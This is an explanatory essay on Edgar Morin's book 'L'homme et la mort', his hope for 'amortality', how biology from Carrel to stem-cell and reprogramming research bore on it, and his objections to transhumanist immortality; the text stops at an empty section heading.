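# Edgar Morin on transhumanism, the "homme augmenté" and the dream of amortality

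## What did Morin say about death and immortality in "L'homme et la mort"?

Edgar Morin was a French sociologist and philosopher, best known for *La Méthode*, a six-volume work on how to think about complex things without dividing them among separate disciplines. According to Tageblatt's *Hommage à Edgar Morin* (2026), he was born in Paris on 8 July 1921 and died there on 29 May 2026, aged 104. He fought in the Resistance as a young man, as Zaretsky recounts in *In the course of his 104 years, he resisted the Nazis* (2026). In 1950 he became a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and left the Communist Party at about the same time. *L'homme et la mort* ("Man and Death") appeared in 1951. In CNRS Le Journal's *Edgar Morin ou l’éloge de la pensée complexe*, Morin calls it his first important book. Gomez Garcia (1996) places it in the earliest stage of Morin's work,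 well before the theory of complexity.

Morin had personal reasons for writing about death. His mother died when he was nine, and the Germans killed several of his friends during the war. He was also out of work. In EspacesTemps' *Construire des objets de connaissance*, an interview about his career, he recalls that an acquaintance who ran a small series at the publisher Corrêa asked him for a short book. He chose death as his subject and spent his days at the Bibliothèque nationale, where the catalogue had almost nothing under that heading. He found his material scattered across ethnography, psychoanalysis, the history of religions and biology. He wanted to understand why people dread death yet risk their lives for a cause, and why humans, who die like every other animal, are the only ones to expect an afterlife. He also hoped that scientists would push natural death further and further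 back, and adds that he probably did so because he found the idea of death unbearable.

### Amortality and immortality

Morin hoped for what he called *amortalité*, or amortality, a life without a fixed biological end in which people can put death off indefinitely but can still die by accident, violence or disease. He holds that humans cannot have immortality, which is the impossibility of dying.

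A three-hundred-year-old woman whose body repairs itself so well that she has the heart and arteries of a thirty-year-old would be amortal, since nothing inside her sets a date for her death, but she would not be immortal, since a plane crash could still kill her. Morin gives the examples of a plane crash and a bomb that blows up the house in a conversation of May 2014, published as Morin and Mazzeo's *Mai perdere la curiosità!* (2014). He says there that he had expected science to drive death back "indefinitely", by which he does not mean infinitely. He does not always keep to this distinction. Later in the same conversation he describes people with a life expectancy of 500 or 600 years as amortal and then, a few sentences on, speaks of a society of immortals.

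Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing and limited mental capacity. An *homme augmenté* ("augmented human") is a person whose abilities technology has raised above the normal human range. A person can be augmented without being amortal, or amortal without being augmented. For example, someone with an implant that triples their memory could still die of old age at eighty, while an amortal person may have an ordinary mind. *L'homme et la mort* (1951) is about amortality. Morin took up augmentation and transhumanism much later, and in 2014 he described "transhumanity" as a humanity with qualities that the present one lacks.

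### Why death is a trauma

Before he gets to this, Morin spends most of the book asking what happens to people when they face death, and why. His argument is easiest to follow in the long quotations from the 1974 Spanish translation in Mirza's *La conciencia de la mortalidad y su impacto en la vida*, a psychology thesis from Uruguay.

Morin starts from the fact that humans know they will die. Animals flee danger and some behave oddly around their dead, but he attributes this to instinct, through which the species, rather than the individual animal, "knows" death. Prehistorians trace the beginnings of humanity by its tools, and Morin adds graves as evidence because people who bury their dead are troubled by death. Since nobody lives through their own death, people learn that they will die by watching someone else die and seeing what becomes of the body.

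This knowledge is split from the start. People recognise death as an event that happened to a particular person on a particular day, but at the same time they refuse to accept it as a passage into nothing. Morin finds disquiet and horror between the recognition and the refusal. They show in mourning, in the terror of the decomposing corpse, and in the taboos and rites with which the living try to keep the dead from harming them.

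According to Morin, the loss of individuality is what these have in common. The idea of death has no content of its own, because there is nothing in it to picture. But people can grasp that a particular, irreplaceable person is gone and that they too will die. He calls this shock the trauma of death. The corpse of a stranger or an enemy causes little or none of it, since the living had not recognised that person as an individual.

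Morin describes a circle in which awareness of death produces trauma, the trauma produces belief in immortality, and the trauma also makes both the awareness and the belief more vivid. He traces all of this to people's assertion of their own individuality. The more strongly they feel themselves to be individuals, the worse death seems and the more they need to escape it.

Morin distinguishes belief in an afterlife, which accepts that people die, from Freud's superficially similar idea that in the unconscious nobody believes in their own death. Morin calls this unconscious state an "amortality" that comes before any recognition of death. He uses the word here to mean not knowing about death, but in the book's final chapter he uses it to mean postponing death.

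The best support for Morin's theory comes from cases where the horror of death fades. If the trauma is about individuals, it should weaken when people stop thinking of themselves as individuals, and Morin argues that this happens in war. The soldier merges with the nation and stops being afraid. In exchange the city gives him glory, a sort of civic immortality in which his name outlasts him. Morin also considers prisoners in the concentration camps, for whom the constant presence of death dulled the fear of it. Mirza cites alongside this the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who wrote that after the first days in Auschwitz even the gas chambers lost their horror. Frankl's testimony confirms the observation but fits the explanation less well, because the prisoners he described were exhausted and expected to die, and had not merged with any cause.

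The theory may also explain too much. Morin applies it to murder, in which the killer asserts himself by transferring his own death to somebody else, and to suicide, in which a person with no remaining ties to life sees only death ahead. A theory that covers the dread of death, the soldier's indifference to it, and the wish to inflict or undergo it is hard to prove wrong.

Mirza cites some rival views. The psychoanalyst Alizade holds that people experience their mortality directly, in fractures, illnesses and failing organs, and not only through the deaths of others. The Indian thinker Krishnamurti thinks people fear death because they do not know what it is. If he is right, a convincing account of death might cure the fear. But if Morin is right that people fear the loss of a particular person, only keeping that person would cure it, and beliefs about the afterlife are attempts to do so.

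### The ghost and the resurrection

Morin finds two old forms of the belief in immortality. In one, a person has a double, a second self that leaves the body at death and lives on as the same person. Ancient Egypt is the familiar example, and Morin lists Egyptian immortality among the conceptions he had to work through for the book. The Egyptians called this second self the *ka*. They left food for it in the tomb because it still needed to eat, and they preserved the body so that it could return.

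The other form is death as rebirth, in which the person really dies and enters a new life through death. Morin told EspacesTemps that the religions of salvation were the first to announce a resurrection, where earlier beliefs had offered only the survival of a ghost. His extreme example is Christianity. *No espelho de O homem e a morte* (Passos, 2025) quotes his claim, from the 1997 Portuguese edition, that no religion has voiced the appeal for individual immortality, or the hatred of death, with more violence or simplicity, and that Christ exists only through death and for its sake. Passos, a theologian, adds that one man's rebirth becomes everybody's because baptism and the Eucharist let each believer take part in Christ's death and resurrection. This last step is more Passos's interpretation than Morin's text.

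In the idea of the double, the individual never quite stops existing, whereas rebirth requires a real death first. Rebirth therefore has a counterpart in nature, which the double does not. Individuals die and their offspring begin again, so the species continues indefinitely, though this is little comfort to the individual. In the last part of the book, Morin calls the species the truly amortal being and sexual reproduction its fountain of youth.

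One exception to this scheme is Buddhism, where, as Morin mentions, deliverance lies in accepting death. The book also contains a related secular idea, that citizens become able to face death when they join their own cause to the common one, in a city that eventually includes all of humanity. Morin calls this virtue, and Mirza reads it as the solution this part of the book leads to, since Morin has until then treated personal immortality as an illusion.

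### Science takes over the wish

Then Morin changes direction, and sets out to find something very like personal immortality after all.

Morin had prepared for this turn early in the book, where he planned to examine first what people have made of death and then death itself, as a biological fact apart from those human ideas. In the closing chapters he asked whether human ingenuity could take the struggle against death beyond its present state, and he thought it could. In the biology of the day, well-fed cells seemed able to live indefinitely, and he concluded from this that death was not a necessity of organic life.

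Morin thinks the myths of ghosts and resurrection were false but accurately recorded a human wish. He writes that the aspiration to immortality and divinity is exactly what separates humans from animals, so a science that delivered amortality would be carrying out the human project by other means. He asks readers to give up the magic of the myths but keep their "sap". They should see the double, the imagined self that outlasts the body, as an angel announcing their own powers rather than as an idol or a prisoner. Morin wants people to build that self and prepare their salvation here on earth. He does not expect laboratory research alone to achieve this, and says that amortality would require a complete change in how people live and organise their societies.

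Morin also writes that amortal humans would still face the death of planets and stars. Having secured their individuality for good, they would come to want its opposite, a loving fusion with the world in which the individual disappears. Morin calls this a positive Nirvana. He reasons that humans have two basic tendencies, to assert themselves as individuals and to take part in the cosmos. These tendencies may reflect the two old beliefs, with the double serving self-assertion and rebirth serving the wish to merge and begin anew.

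Commentators disagree about how much faith Morin placed in science in 1951. Passos thinks he gave it a rather modest place, and cites a passage in which humans face death without gods or effective magic and must expect everything from themselves. Mirza reads him as close to prophetic, transferring infinite power from God to a future humanity. Mirza also quotes Gomez Garcia, who criticizes a dream of perfect harmony in which man becomes a god within the world.

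Mirza and Gomez Garcia have the stronger argument here, and the best evidence for it comes from Morin himself. Looking back in 1970, he wrote that just when he believed he had broken with mythology, he had been writing "the last chapter of the myths of death". He too had been looking for a way out of death. After this admission he can't claim to stand outside the beliefs he was studying, but it tends to support his anthropology. If the wish to survive is as strong as he says, a scholar who has spent several hundred pages exposing it should be as prone to it as anyone else.

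### One book, several endings

Morin first published the book in 1951 as *L'homme et la mort dans l'histoire*. For the second edition, in 1970, he wrote a new preface and a new final chapter. He thought the original ending needed deep revision, because biologists had since given him reasons to think that cells age too, but he saw nothing to correct in the rest of the book. He left the old ending unrevised and put the new chapter after it. According to Riccardo Mazzeo, who edited the 2014 Italian edition, Morin found the old chapter "too beautiful" to withdraw.

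The 1970 preface also revises the book's anthropology. Morin still holds that death marks a more startling break between humans and animals than tools, the brain or language, but he now denies that there is any wall between nature and culture. He went further in a 1976 introduction, which Passos summarises, saying that if he wrote the book again he would start from the paradox of life rather than the paradox of death. He would also stop describing society as a defence against death, because societies live by means of it. Culture has to be passed on only because the old generations die. In 1951, by contrast, he had seen death as an enemy that science might beat.

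Morin wrote more prefaces and told EspacesTemps that he added a criticism with each new edition. He said he was about to add two pages because a biologist had just told him that the first edition had been right. The 2002 preface, which Mazzeo mentions, probably grew out of those pages. The 2014 conversation then opened the Italian edition.

The later editions therefore contain both Morin's hope of 1951 and his retraction of it, so a quotation about amortality means little without its date. At the age of 92, Morin told Mazzeo that death itself had not changed but the conditions of death had, and that if he went on living he would certainly need to write another preface.

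## Why did Morin change his mind about postponing death?

Morin changed his mind twice, both times after talking to biologists, as he and Mazzeo recount in their 2014 conversation. His 1951 hope of postponing death rested on experiments with embryonic cells. He lost it at the Salk Institute, a biology research centre in California where he spent 1969–70. The biologist Jean-Claude Ameisen later told him that his first edition had been right, and the discovery of stem cells in adult bodies gave him further reason to hope.

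That account is broadly right, but Morin gave up less of his earlier view in 1970 than he later remembered, and some of the biology that persuaded him turned out to be wrong.

### The chicken heart that would not die

Morin told EspacesTemps that in 1951 the interesting scientists on this subject were Élie Metchnikoff, a zoologist who studied immunity and old age, and Alexis Carrel, a French surgeon working in New York. According to Ramakrishnan's *Immortality was ‘scientifically proven’ in 1910s. But cancer cells compromised the study*, Carrel was already famous for reconnecting severed blood vessels when he began to wonder whether his flasks held the secret of immortality.

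In January 1912 Carrel put a piece of a chick embryo's heart in a flask. His staff fed it with plasma and chick embryo extract, and trimmed it whenever it outgrew its container. They kept the culture going until 1946, two years after Carrel's death. Few chickens live much past ten, so the cells had apparently lived several times as long as a chicken can.

Morin based his 1951 ending on results like this. In the passages that Mirza quotes and summarises, single-celled organisms are potentially immortal, and death appears late in evolution, when cells specialise and lose the ability to renew themselves. If that is right, the only natural death is an accident. A human cell kept on its own could live indefinitely, so science only had to give the whole body the same ability.

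But Carrel was wrong. Other laboratories could not keep ordinary chicken cells alive for nearly as long. The usual explanation is that the embryo extract contained living cells, so Carrel's staff added fresh ones each time they fed the culture. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in the laboratory knew.

In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead, of the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, published *The Serial Cultivation of Human Diploid Cell Strains*. They grew 25 strains of cells from human fetal tissue. Whenever a culture filled its bottle, they split it between two new ones, so each split marked one doubling of the population. The cells divided briskly for months, then slowed, and stopped after about fifty doublings. That is enough to turn one cell into about a million billion, roughly thirty times as many as a human body contains, but Carrel's cells were supposed to divide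 without limit.

To test whether the food or a hidden virus was stopping the cells from dividing, Hayflick and Moorhead mixed old cells from a male with young cells from a female in the same bottle. By the time a separate culture of the old male cells had stopped dividing, only female cells remained in the mixture. Both kinds had been exposed to the same food and germs, so the limit had to lie in the cells themselves.

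In *Conquista da morte*, a popular book on ageing research, Silverstein takes the fifty divisions as evidence that our genes programme us to age. Biologists later traced the limit more specifically to telomeres, the stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes, which shorten at each division. *Extension of Life-Span by Introduction of Telomerase into Normal Human Cells* (Bodnar and colleagues, 1998) reports that cells given the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres went at least twenty doublings past their usual limit. Most cancers switch on the same enzyme, which suggests that the limit helps protect people from tumours.

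Hayflick and Moorhead had done enough to refute Morin's 1951 argument nine years before he revised his book. In his interviews with both Mazzeo and EspacesTemps, he mentions neither of them and credits another scientist, Leslie Orgel, with changing his mind.

### Orgel's errors

Orgel was a British chemist at the Salk Institute, where Morin learned the new biology of the genetic code. Scientists had not yet worked out the code when Morin wrote the first edition.

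Orgel set out his error theory of ageing in *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis and Its Relevance to Ageing* (1963). A cell copies instructions from its DNA into RNA and uses the RNA to make proteins, including some that form part of the machinery for making proteins. If the cell makes a faulty part, the machinery becomes less accurate and produces more faulty parts, which reduce its accuracy further. Eventually the errors overwhelm the cell in what biologists call an "error catastrophe".

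In his 2014 summary, Morin says that death is inevitable, although it is not programmed in the way that the fall of leaves is. He attributes the errors to the quantum character of matter at this scale and adds that even bacteria cannot escape them. Orgel's argument does not need quantum physics, only machinery that sometimes makes mistakes and whose products include the machinery itself.

Whether a catastrophe follows depends on how many new errors each old one causes. Suppose that *e* is the error rate in one generation of the machinery, *R* is the rate that would occur even with perfect machinery, and *a* is the number of new errors that each existing error adds. The next generation's error rate is then

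*R* + *a* × *e*

If *a* is 1 or more, errors grow without end, but if *a* is less than 1, the error rate settles at *R* / (1 − *a*). For example, with *R* at one in 10,000 and *a* at one half, the rate rises to two in 10,000 and stays there. Orgel conceded this in a 1970 correction to his paper, withdrawing the claim that catastrophe was inevitable. Morin published a new final chapter based on that claim the same year.

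Experiments also counted against the theory. In *On the Translational Error Theory of Aging*, Edelmann and Gallant (1977) gave bacteria streptomycin, an antibiotic that makes them misread their genetic instructions. Errors increased and then levelled off, and the bacteria kept growing. In *Protein Synthetic Errors Do Not Increase during Aging of Cultured Human Fibroblasts*, Harley and colleagues (1980) reported that old human cells in culture made no more errors in building proteins than young ones.

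Errors in DNA itself are a more plausible cause of ageing. In *Somatic Mutation Rates Scale with Lifespan across Mammals*, Cagan and colleagues (2022) counted mutations in the gut cells of sixteen species. The longest-lived species live about thirty times as long as the shortest-lived, but the number of mutations at the end of life varied only about threefold, because long-lived animals accumulate them more slowly. This correlation does not prove that mutations cause ageing, but it gives some support to Morin's general picture of accumulating mistakes. It also undermines his conclusion, because mice and humans are subject to the same physics, yet evolution has given humans a much slower rate of error.

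Morin's other reason in 1970 was the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of an isolated system towards disorder. He thought it ruled out a perpetual motion of life. But a body is not an isolated system, because it takes in food and can use the energy to repair itself. The second law limits the life of the universe, but it has very little bearing on whether a person can live to 200.

### How much Morin gave up in 1970

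Morin told Mazzeo that he accepted the facts in 1970 with some nostalgia. He thinks people only mature at about fifty, after some experience of work, love and friendship. This is rather late, and extra years would have let them use that experience.

Morin is less resigned than that in the 1970 chapter. Bastos (2016), in *A morte e o homem*, a Brazilian thesis on Morin and the philosopher Paul Ricœur, quotes Morin calling biological amortality the cornerstone of his system of "earthly salvation" and finding it less and less conceivable. But in the same chapter Morin still hopes to "reform" death by lengthening individual lives. According to Mirza, he distinguishes the death typical of our species, which science may be able to put off, from a "quantum" death caused by accumulated errors. He then cites scientists who put the absolute limit on lifespan, set by radiation damage to genes, at more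 than 2,000 years.

This is a strange sort of acceptance, because Morin still hoped that death could be postponed for a very long time. He had given up the idea that death is foreign to life, and with it the promise of postponing death without limit. But someone who expected to die at eighty would not be disappointed in science on learning that the limit was 2,000 years.

He also kept his hope for a transformed humanity. Bastos quotes a passage in which longer lives break up the fixed stages of youth and old age, letting people combine the best of adolescence and maturity without having to become what Morin calls the "techno-bourgeois" adult. He expected this to end in a "metanthrope", a being beyond the present individual and species.

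In 1970 Morin treated the cell as amortal in principle, since it can correct and regenerate itself, and treated its decay as a malfunction. Mirza makes the good objection that this sounds as if nature had meant cells to last and had failed. If decay comes from the system that keeps a cell alive, as Morin also holds, it is hard to see why it should count as a fault.

### Ameisen and the stem cells

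Morin had changed his mind a second time well before the conversation with Mazzeo. Bastos finds the change in the fifth volume of *La Méthode*, published in 2001. Morin writes there that his early optimism came from Condorcet, the Enlightenment philosopher who expected the average human life to keep lengthening without end. He explains why he dropped the idea as a myth in 1970, then revives it under the name "demortality", which would postpone natural death and some accidental deaths but never abolish them.

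Morin attributes the change to Ameisen, an immunologist whose book *La sculpture du vivant* appeared in 1999. He told Mazzeo that Ameisen had said the means now existed, in theory, to delay death and to keep some youthfulness during the extra years. In both interviews Morin remembers the remark as part of a conversation, whereas Bastos's summary places it in the book.

Ameisen's book is about apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Hands form in the womb partly because the cells between the fingers destroy themselves. Ameisen argues that every cell carries the means of its own destruction and survives only while signals from other cells keep it from using them. Morin could find encouragement in this because, if many cells die because of signals rather than wear, changing the signals might keep them alive.

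Better evidence came from worms. In *A C. elegans Mutant That Lives Twice as Long as Wild Type*, Kenyon and colleagues (1993) doubled the lifespan of a tiny roundworm by altering a single gene. If lifespan depended only on an unavoidable build-up of errors, one gene should not make so much difference. But these worms normally live two or three weeks, and similar changes in mammals have had much smaller effects.

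Morin was most excited by the discovery of stem cells in adults. Stem cells can renew themselves and produce more specialised cells. He told Mazzeo that biologists had believed they worked only in the embryo, and had then found them in adult tissue, including the brain. This history is slightly wrong, because James Till and Ernest McCulloch had found good evidence of blood-forming stem cells in the bone marrow of adult mice by 1961, before Morin went to California. The surprise in the 1990s was finding stem cells in the adult brain. Morin also describes these cells as able to make any type of cell, which is true of cells in the early embryo but not of adult stem cells in general. Blood-forming stem cells, for example, do not normally make liver or brain cells.

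He mentions that stem cells had repaired a badly damaged mouse heart. He does not name the experiment, but the most famous claim of this kind is in *Bone Marrow Cells Regenerate Infarcted Myocardium*, where Orlic and colleagues (2001) injected marrow cells into mice after heart attacks and reported that new muscle filled 68% of the damaged area within nine days. Murry and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Haematopoietic Stem Cells Do Not Transdifferentiate into Cardiac Myocytes in Myocardial Infarcts* and found that the marrow cells did not turn into heart muscle. In 2018 Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital asked journals to retract 31 papers from the laboratory of Piero Anversa, the senior scientist behind the original claim.

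Morin did see the main danger, that stem cells growing out of control behave like a cancer. Amariglio and colleagues (2009) describe such a case in *Donor-Derived Brain Tumor Following Neural Stem Cell Transplantation in an Ataxia Telangiectasia Patient*. Doctors in Moscow had injected fetal neural stem cells into a boy with a rare inherited disease. Four years after the first treatment, he had tumours in his brain and spine, which had grown from the donated cells. Morin thought it very likely that scientists would eventually learn to control stem cells, and admitted that they might already have made progress he had not heard about.

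### A surviving cell line and a surviving person

Henrietta Lacks, an American woman, died of cervical cancer in October 1951, the year Morin's book appeared. Her doctors had taken cells from the tumour some months earlier, and laboratories around the world still grow them. These cells really can divide indefinitely, as Carrel claimed his chicken cells could, but their survival did not keep Lacks alive.

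A cell line survives because its cells keep dividing. Morin remarks to Mazzeo that each new cell is at once the mother, sister and brother of the other. A person can't survive this way, because most neurons in the brain never divide and have to last a lifetime. Memories depend on how those neurons connect to one another, so a fresh set with the same DNA would not contain the old memories. Morin argued in 1951 that people dread the loss of a particular, irreplaceable individual, and by that standard keeping someone's cells alive in a flask forever would be no consolation.

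The Harvard biologist George Wald (1970) makes a similar point about eggs and sperm in his lecture *The Origin of Death*. These cells belong to a line that has never died out since life began, so humans already have a kind of immortality, but not in the body, which is the part they want to keep.

So the inference from cells to people was weak even before anyone discredited Carrel's experiment. Immortal cells would refute the argument that a very long life is impossible because all living matter must wear out, but they would not show how to keep a whole organism alive. The Hayflick limit is equally weak evidence that a very long life is impossible, because people do not die from running out of cell divisions. *Relationship between Donor Age and the Replicative Lifespan of Human Cells in Culture* (Cristofalo et al., 1998) found no significant link between the age of healthy donors and the number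 of doublings left in their skin cells.

### Ageing research in 2025 and 2026

In *Transhumanisme*, a 2018 opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal, the neuroscientists Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani dismiss a life of 300 years as a fantasy. They call ageing inescapable but see serious hope of a healthier old age. The evidence on how long people now live mostly supports them.

Nobody has broken the record of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 aged 122. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan*, found that the highest reported age at death stopped rising in the 1990s, and suggested a natural limit of about 115, which very few people exceed. Barbi and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *The Plateau of Human Mortality*. They studied nearly 4,000 Italians aged 105 or over and found that the risk of dying stops rising at that age and stays at roughly 50% a year.

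If Barbi and colleagues are right, there is no fixed maximum age, but in practice this is not Morin's amortality. With a 50% risk of dying each year, a person of 110 has about one chance in 33,000 of reaching 125. To get what Morin wanted, the risk would have to level off much earlier in life, while it was still low.

Average lifespans are not heading that way either. In *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast that no group born in a single year between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live to 100 on average. Earlier generations gained so much largely because fewer children died, a gain that cannot be repeated. But the forecasts extend past trends, so they cannot account for a treatment that slows ageing, which does not exist yet. In *Heritability of Intrinsic Human Life Span Is About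 50% When Confounding Factors Are Addressed*, Shenhar and colleagues (2026) give some reason to look for such a treatment. Once they removed deaths from outside causes such as accidents and infections, genes explained about half of the variation in lifespan, roughly double the usual estimate.

Such treatments already exist for mice. In *The Geroprotectors Trametinib and Rapamycin Combine Additively to Extend Mouse Healthspan and Lifespan*, Gkioni and colleagues (2025) gave mice trametinib, a cancer drug, and rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system. Median lifespan rose by about 35% in females and 27% in males. The evidence on rapamycin in humans is thinner. In the PEARL trial, Moel and colleagues (2025) gave healthy older adults low weekly doses for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome tested, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported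 less pain. The trial was far too short to show whether the drug affects lifespan.

In the research closest to Morin's old hope, scientists try to reset the age of cells. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic one. Doing this fully inside an animal is dangerous, because the cells lose their specialised identity and can form tumours. Researchers therefore switch the genes on only partly or briefly, hoping that a nerve cell, for example, will become younger but remain a nerve cell. Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Reprogramming to Recover Youthful Epigenetic Information and Restore Vision*, left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and used the other three to improve the sight of old mice and of mice with a form of glaucoma.

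Macip and colleagues (2024) gave the same three genes to very old mice, at 124 weeks, and reported a 109% increase in their median remaining life. But the mice had only about nine weeks left to begin with, so the gain measured over the whole life is about 7%.

In *Senescence-Resistant Human Mesenchymal Progenitor Cells Counter Aging in Primates*, Lei and colleagues (2025) engineered human stem cells to resist ageing and stress, and gave them to elderly macaques for 44 weeks. Several tissues, including the brain, looked younger by molecular measures. The team found no tumours, but did not test whether the monkeys lived longer.

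Stem cells have so far done better in people at replacing a failed part than at slowing ageing. In *Stem Cell–Derived, Fully Differentiated Islets for Type 1 Diabetes*, Reichman and colleagues (2025) gave twelve patients a full dose of insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. A year later, ten of them no longer needed insulin injections, though the patients had to take drugs to stop their immune systems from rejecting the cells. This resembles Morin's prediction to Mazzeo that doctors would one day replace worn-out organs as a mechanic changes spark plugs.

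Partial reprogramming reached the point of human trials in January 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company Life Biosciences to test its three-gene treatment in people with glaucoma or a kind of stroke of the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety, but also measures whether patients see better. It will not show whether the treatment lengthens life.

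## Why did Morin reject immortality but welcome a longer life?

In a 2014 conversation with Mazzeo, Morin says it would be good to have the chance to live to 120, and that the transhumanist idea of growing old while staying youthful has a real basis. But he complains that defenders of this idea talk about immortality, which he finds horrifying. He concludes that it would be better to banish immortality altogether.

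Morin's own wish was modest, since Jeanne Calment had already reached 122. Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former French education minister who defends transhumanism, wants more. In *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*, Ferry (2023) gives transhumanism's first goal as a life of 130 to 150 years in good health. He classes immortality and uploaded minds separately, as "posthumanism", and dismisses them as fantasies. He thinks critics dwell on them because they make transhumanism easy to ridicule.

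So Morin and Ferry agree that nobody will live forever. But Morin had real opponents. CNRS Le Journal mentions Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon and entrepreneur who announced "the death of death". In *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?* (2019), the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez writes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has no intention of dying, and that the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey keeps telling interviewers that the first person to live a thousand years is already alive. But Diéguez adds that the companies in this field promise a life of indefinite length and admit that accidents would still kill people. Morin called this amortality, so it matters which of his objections to immortality also apply to it.

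Morin gives five objections to immortality but does not group them by type. Three are reasons to think it impossible (the death of the sun, accidents, and microbes), and two are reasons to think it undesirable (greater anguish and the loss of new generations).

### Can anyone live forever?

Morin argues from the second law of thermodynamics that the universe itself will die. The sun will go out one day, and if humanity moved to another planet, it would depend on another star that would also go out. This is a good argument against immortality, but it has no force against amortality. The best reply for a defender of life extension is to concede it and point out that the sun has about five billion years left, which is more than enough for anyone who hopes to live to 150, or even 5,000.

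Accidents and violence are more pressing. As an illustration, suppose that ageing no longer kills anyone and that everybody, at every age, has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in any given year. The share of people still alive after *t* years is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/2000)

Half of them would die within about 1,386 years, 78% would live to 500, and fewer than 1% would reach 10,000. If eight billion people started out together, on average only one would be left after about 46,000 years, and all of them would be dead long before the sun burned out.

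The assumed risk is fairly realistic. DREES (2025), the statistics office of the French health ministry, puts the death rate from external causes, such as accidents, suicides and homicides, at 61.7 per 100,000 people a year, or about 1 in 1,620. At that rate, half would die within about 1,120 years and 73% would live to 500. This rate probably overstates the danger to people who do not age, because many fatal accidents are falls by frail old people. It also includes suicides, which DREES (2026) lists with accidents as the main external causes. Morin did not have suicides in mind when he talked about plane crashes.

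*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to Swiss death rates from all causes. If people kept the risk of a 30-year-old for good, half would still be alive after 1,759 years. With the risk of an eight-year-old, the figure is 10,395 years. Adding back just one part of ageing, the mutations that build up in DNA and kill cells, lowers the median to between 146 and 194 years. The brain and the heart are the weak points because they mostly can't replace dead cells by division, whereas the liver could renew itself for thousands of years. This is only a model, and it leaves out treatments that would supply new cells. But if it is roughly right, people could conceivably reach Ferry's 150 years without repairing mutations, but not Morin's 500. They would have to solve the problem of mutations before plane crashes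 became the main limit on their lives.

Either way, accidents rule out immortality but not amortality, which allows for them.

Morin also argues that humans will never be rid of bacteria and viruses. He thinks biologists in the 1960s were naive to expect antibiotics to eliminate bacteria, which exchange DNA and are strongest in hospitals, where people fight them hardest. Influenza changes every year, and new viruses keep appearing. He repeated this argument in *Le Monde* on his hundredth birthday, in a passage quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La citation de la semaine par Edgar Morin*. He added that people could not live without bacteria, which the gut needs, and that all this affects transhumanism's "dream of immortality".

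Morin is right about the facts, apart from one detail. He told Mazzeo that bacteria become resistant because they communicate, not by chance. But the mutations behind resistance do arise by chance. Antibiotics then kill the bacteria that lack them, and the survivors can pass on the useful genes.

But medicine only has to stay ahead of microbes, not eliminate them. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães, who thinks that people without cellular ageing could live for a thousand years or more, told Scientific American that his great-grandfather died of pneumonia in the 1920s, while he caught it as a child and recovered with a dose of penicillin. Even if a new epidemic killed 1% of the population every century, only about 5% of people would die this way over 500 years. A far worse epidemic is possible, but it would also endanger people with ordinary lifespans. Morin himself lists death from viruses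 and bacteria alongside accidental death, as things people will always be exposed to. If a fatal infection counts as a kind of accident, the risk of infection is also an objection only to immortality, not to a longer life.

### Would people be more afraid of death?

Morin also objects to amortality because of the anguish it could cause. He says that people who know they must die are anxious about it, but can at least tell themselves to accept their fate. If they could die only in an accident, a bombing or a jealous attack, he thinks they would find death harder to accept.

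Morin brings up the fear of dying in an accident while attacking immortality, but someone who cannot die has nothing to fear from a plane crash. The objection applies instead to amortality, which he himself had hoped for in 1951.

The idea that people in an amortal society would fear death more has some merit. People already find the death of a twenty-year-old harder to accept than the death of a ninety-year-old, and in an amortal society every death would be more like that of the twenty-year-old. People would also have more to lose. A one-in-a-million risk of death takes an average of 26 minutes of life from someone with 50 years left, but about 17 hours from someone with 2,000 years left. People with that long to live might reasonably give up mountaineering, and perhaps cars. Morin's own theory, that a stronger sense of individuality makes death more dreadful, supports the same conclusion.

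Ferry would put less value on acceptance. He quotes Cicero, who compared life to a fruit that ripens and falls and thought a wise person should accept this calmly, but replies that nature is no guide to how people should live. The weak and the sick die in nature, he argues, and pensions and free health care are unnatural too. He sees transhumanism as part of a long democratic movement from enduring things to choosing them, and compares it to marrying for love instead of marrying someone chosen by one's parents.

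Ferry's argument only partly answers Morin. It works for deaths from old age, but Morin was worried about the deaths that would remain, such as those in plane crashes, which nobody chooses. A better answer is that people already live with this risk. A healthy thirty-year-old is far more likely to die this year from an accident than from old age, yet most thirty-year-olds are not terrified. Deaths would also be much rarer. With a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, a village of 1,000 people would have about one funeral every two years, compared with about twelve a year today.

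Later in his conversation with Mazzeo, Morin tells a related story about the death of his friend Claude Lefort, the political philosopher. Three days before Christmas, a doctor told Lefort that he had an incurable cancer and three or four months to live. Lefort asked the doctor to end his life by injection once he began to suffer, and the doctor resisted at first but then agreed. Lefort lived for nearly seven months. He went on reading and making notes, walked to the Jardin du Luxembourg in the mornings and climbed the stairs to his fifth-floor flat. Morin often came at six for a whisky and never heard him complain. When the pain started, Lefort had morphine in hospital, chose to go home, and died peacefully that night.

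Lefort knew that he was going to die, which fits Morin's view that people can make peace with a certainty. But Morin attributes his friend's calm to Lefort's confidence that he could die when the pain came. If that is right, having some control over death helped him, which is closer to Ferry's view. Amortal people could have that control if they chose to die, but not if they died in an accident.

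Morin has no evidence that the possibility of accidental death would cause amortal people as much anguish as he thinks, because nobody has ever been amortal. Even if he is right, it would be strange to prefer certain death at eighty to the risk of dying in a plane crash at three hundred.

### Fewer children

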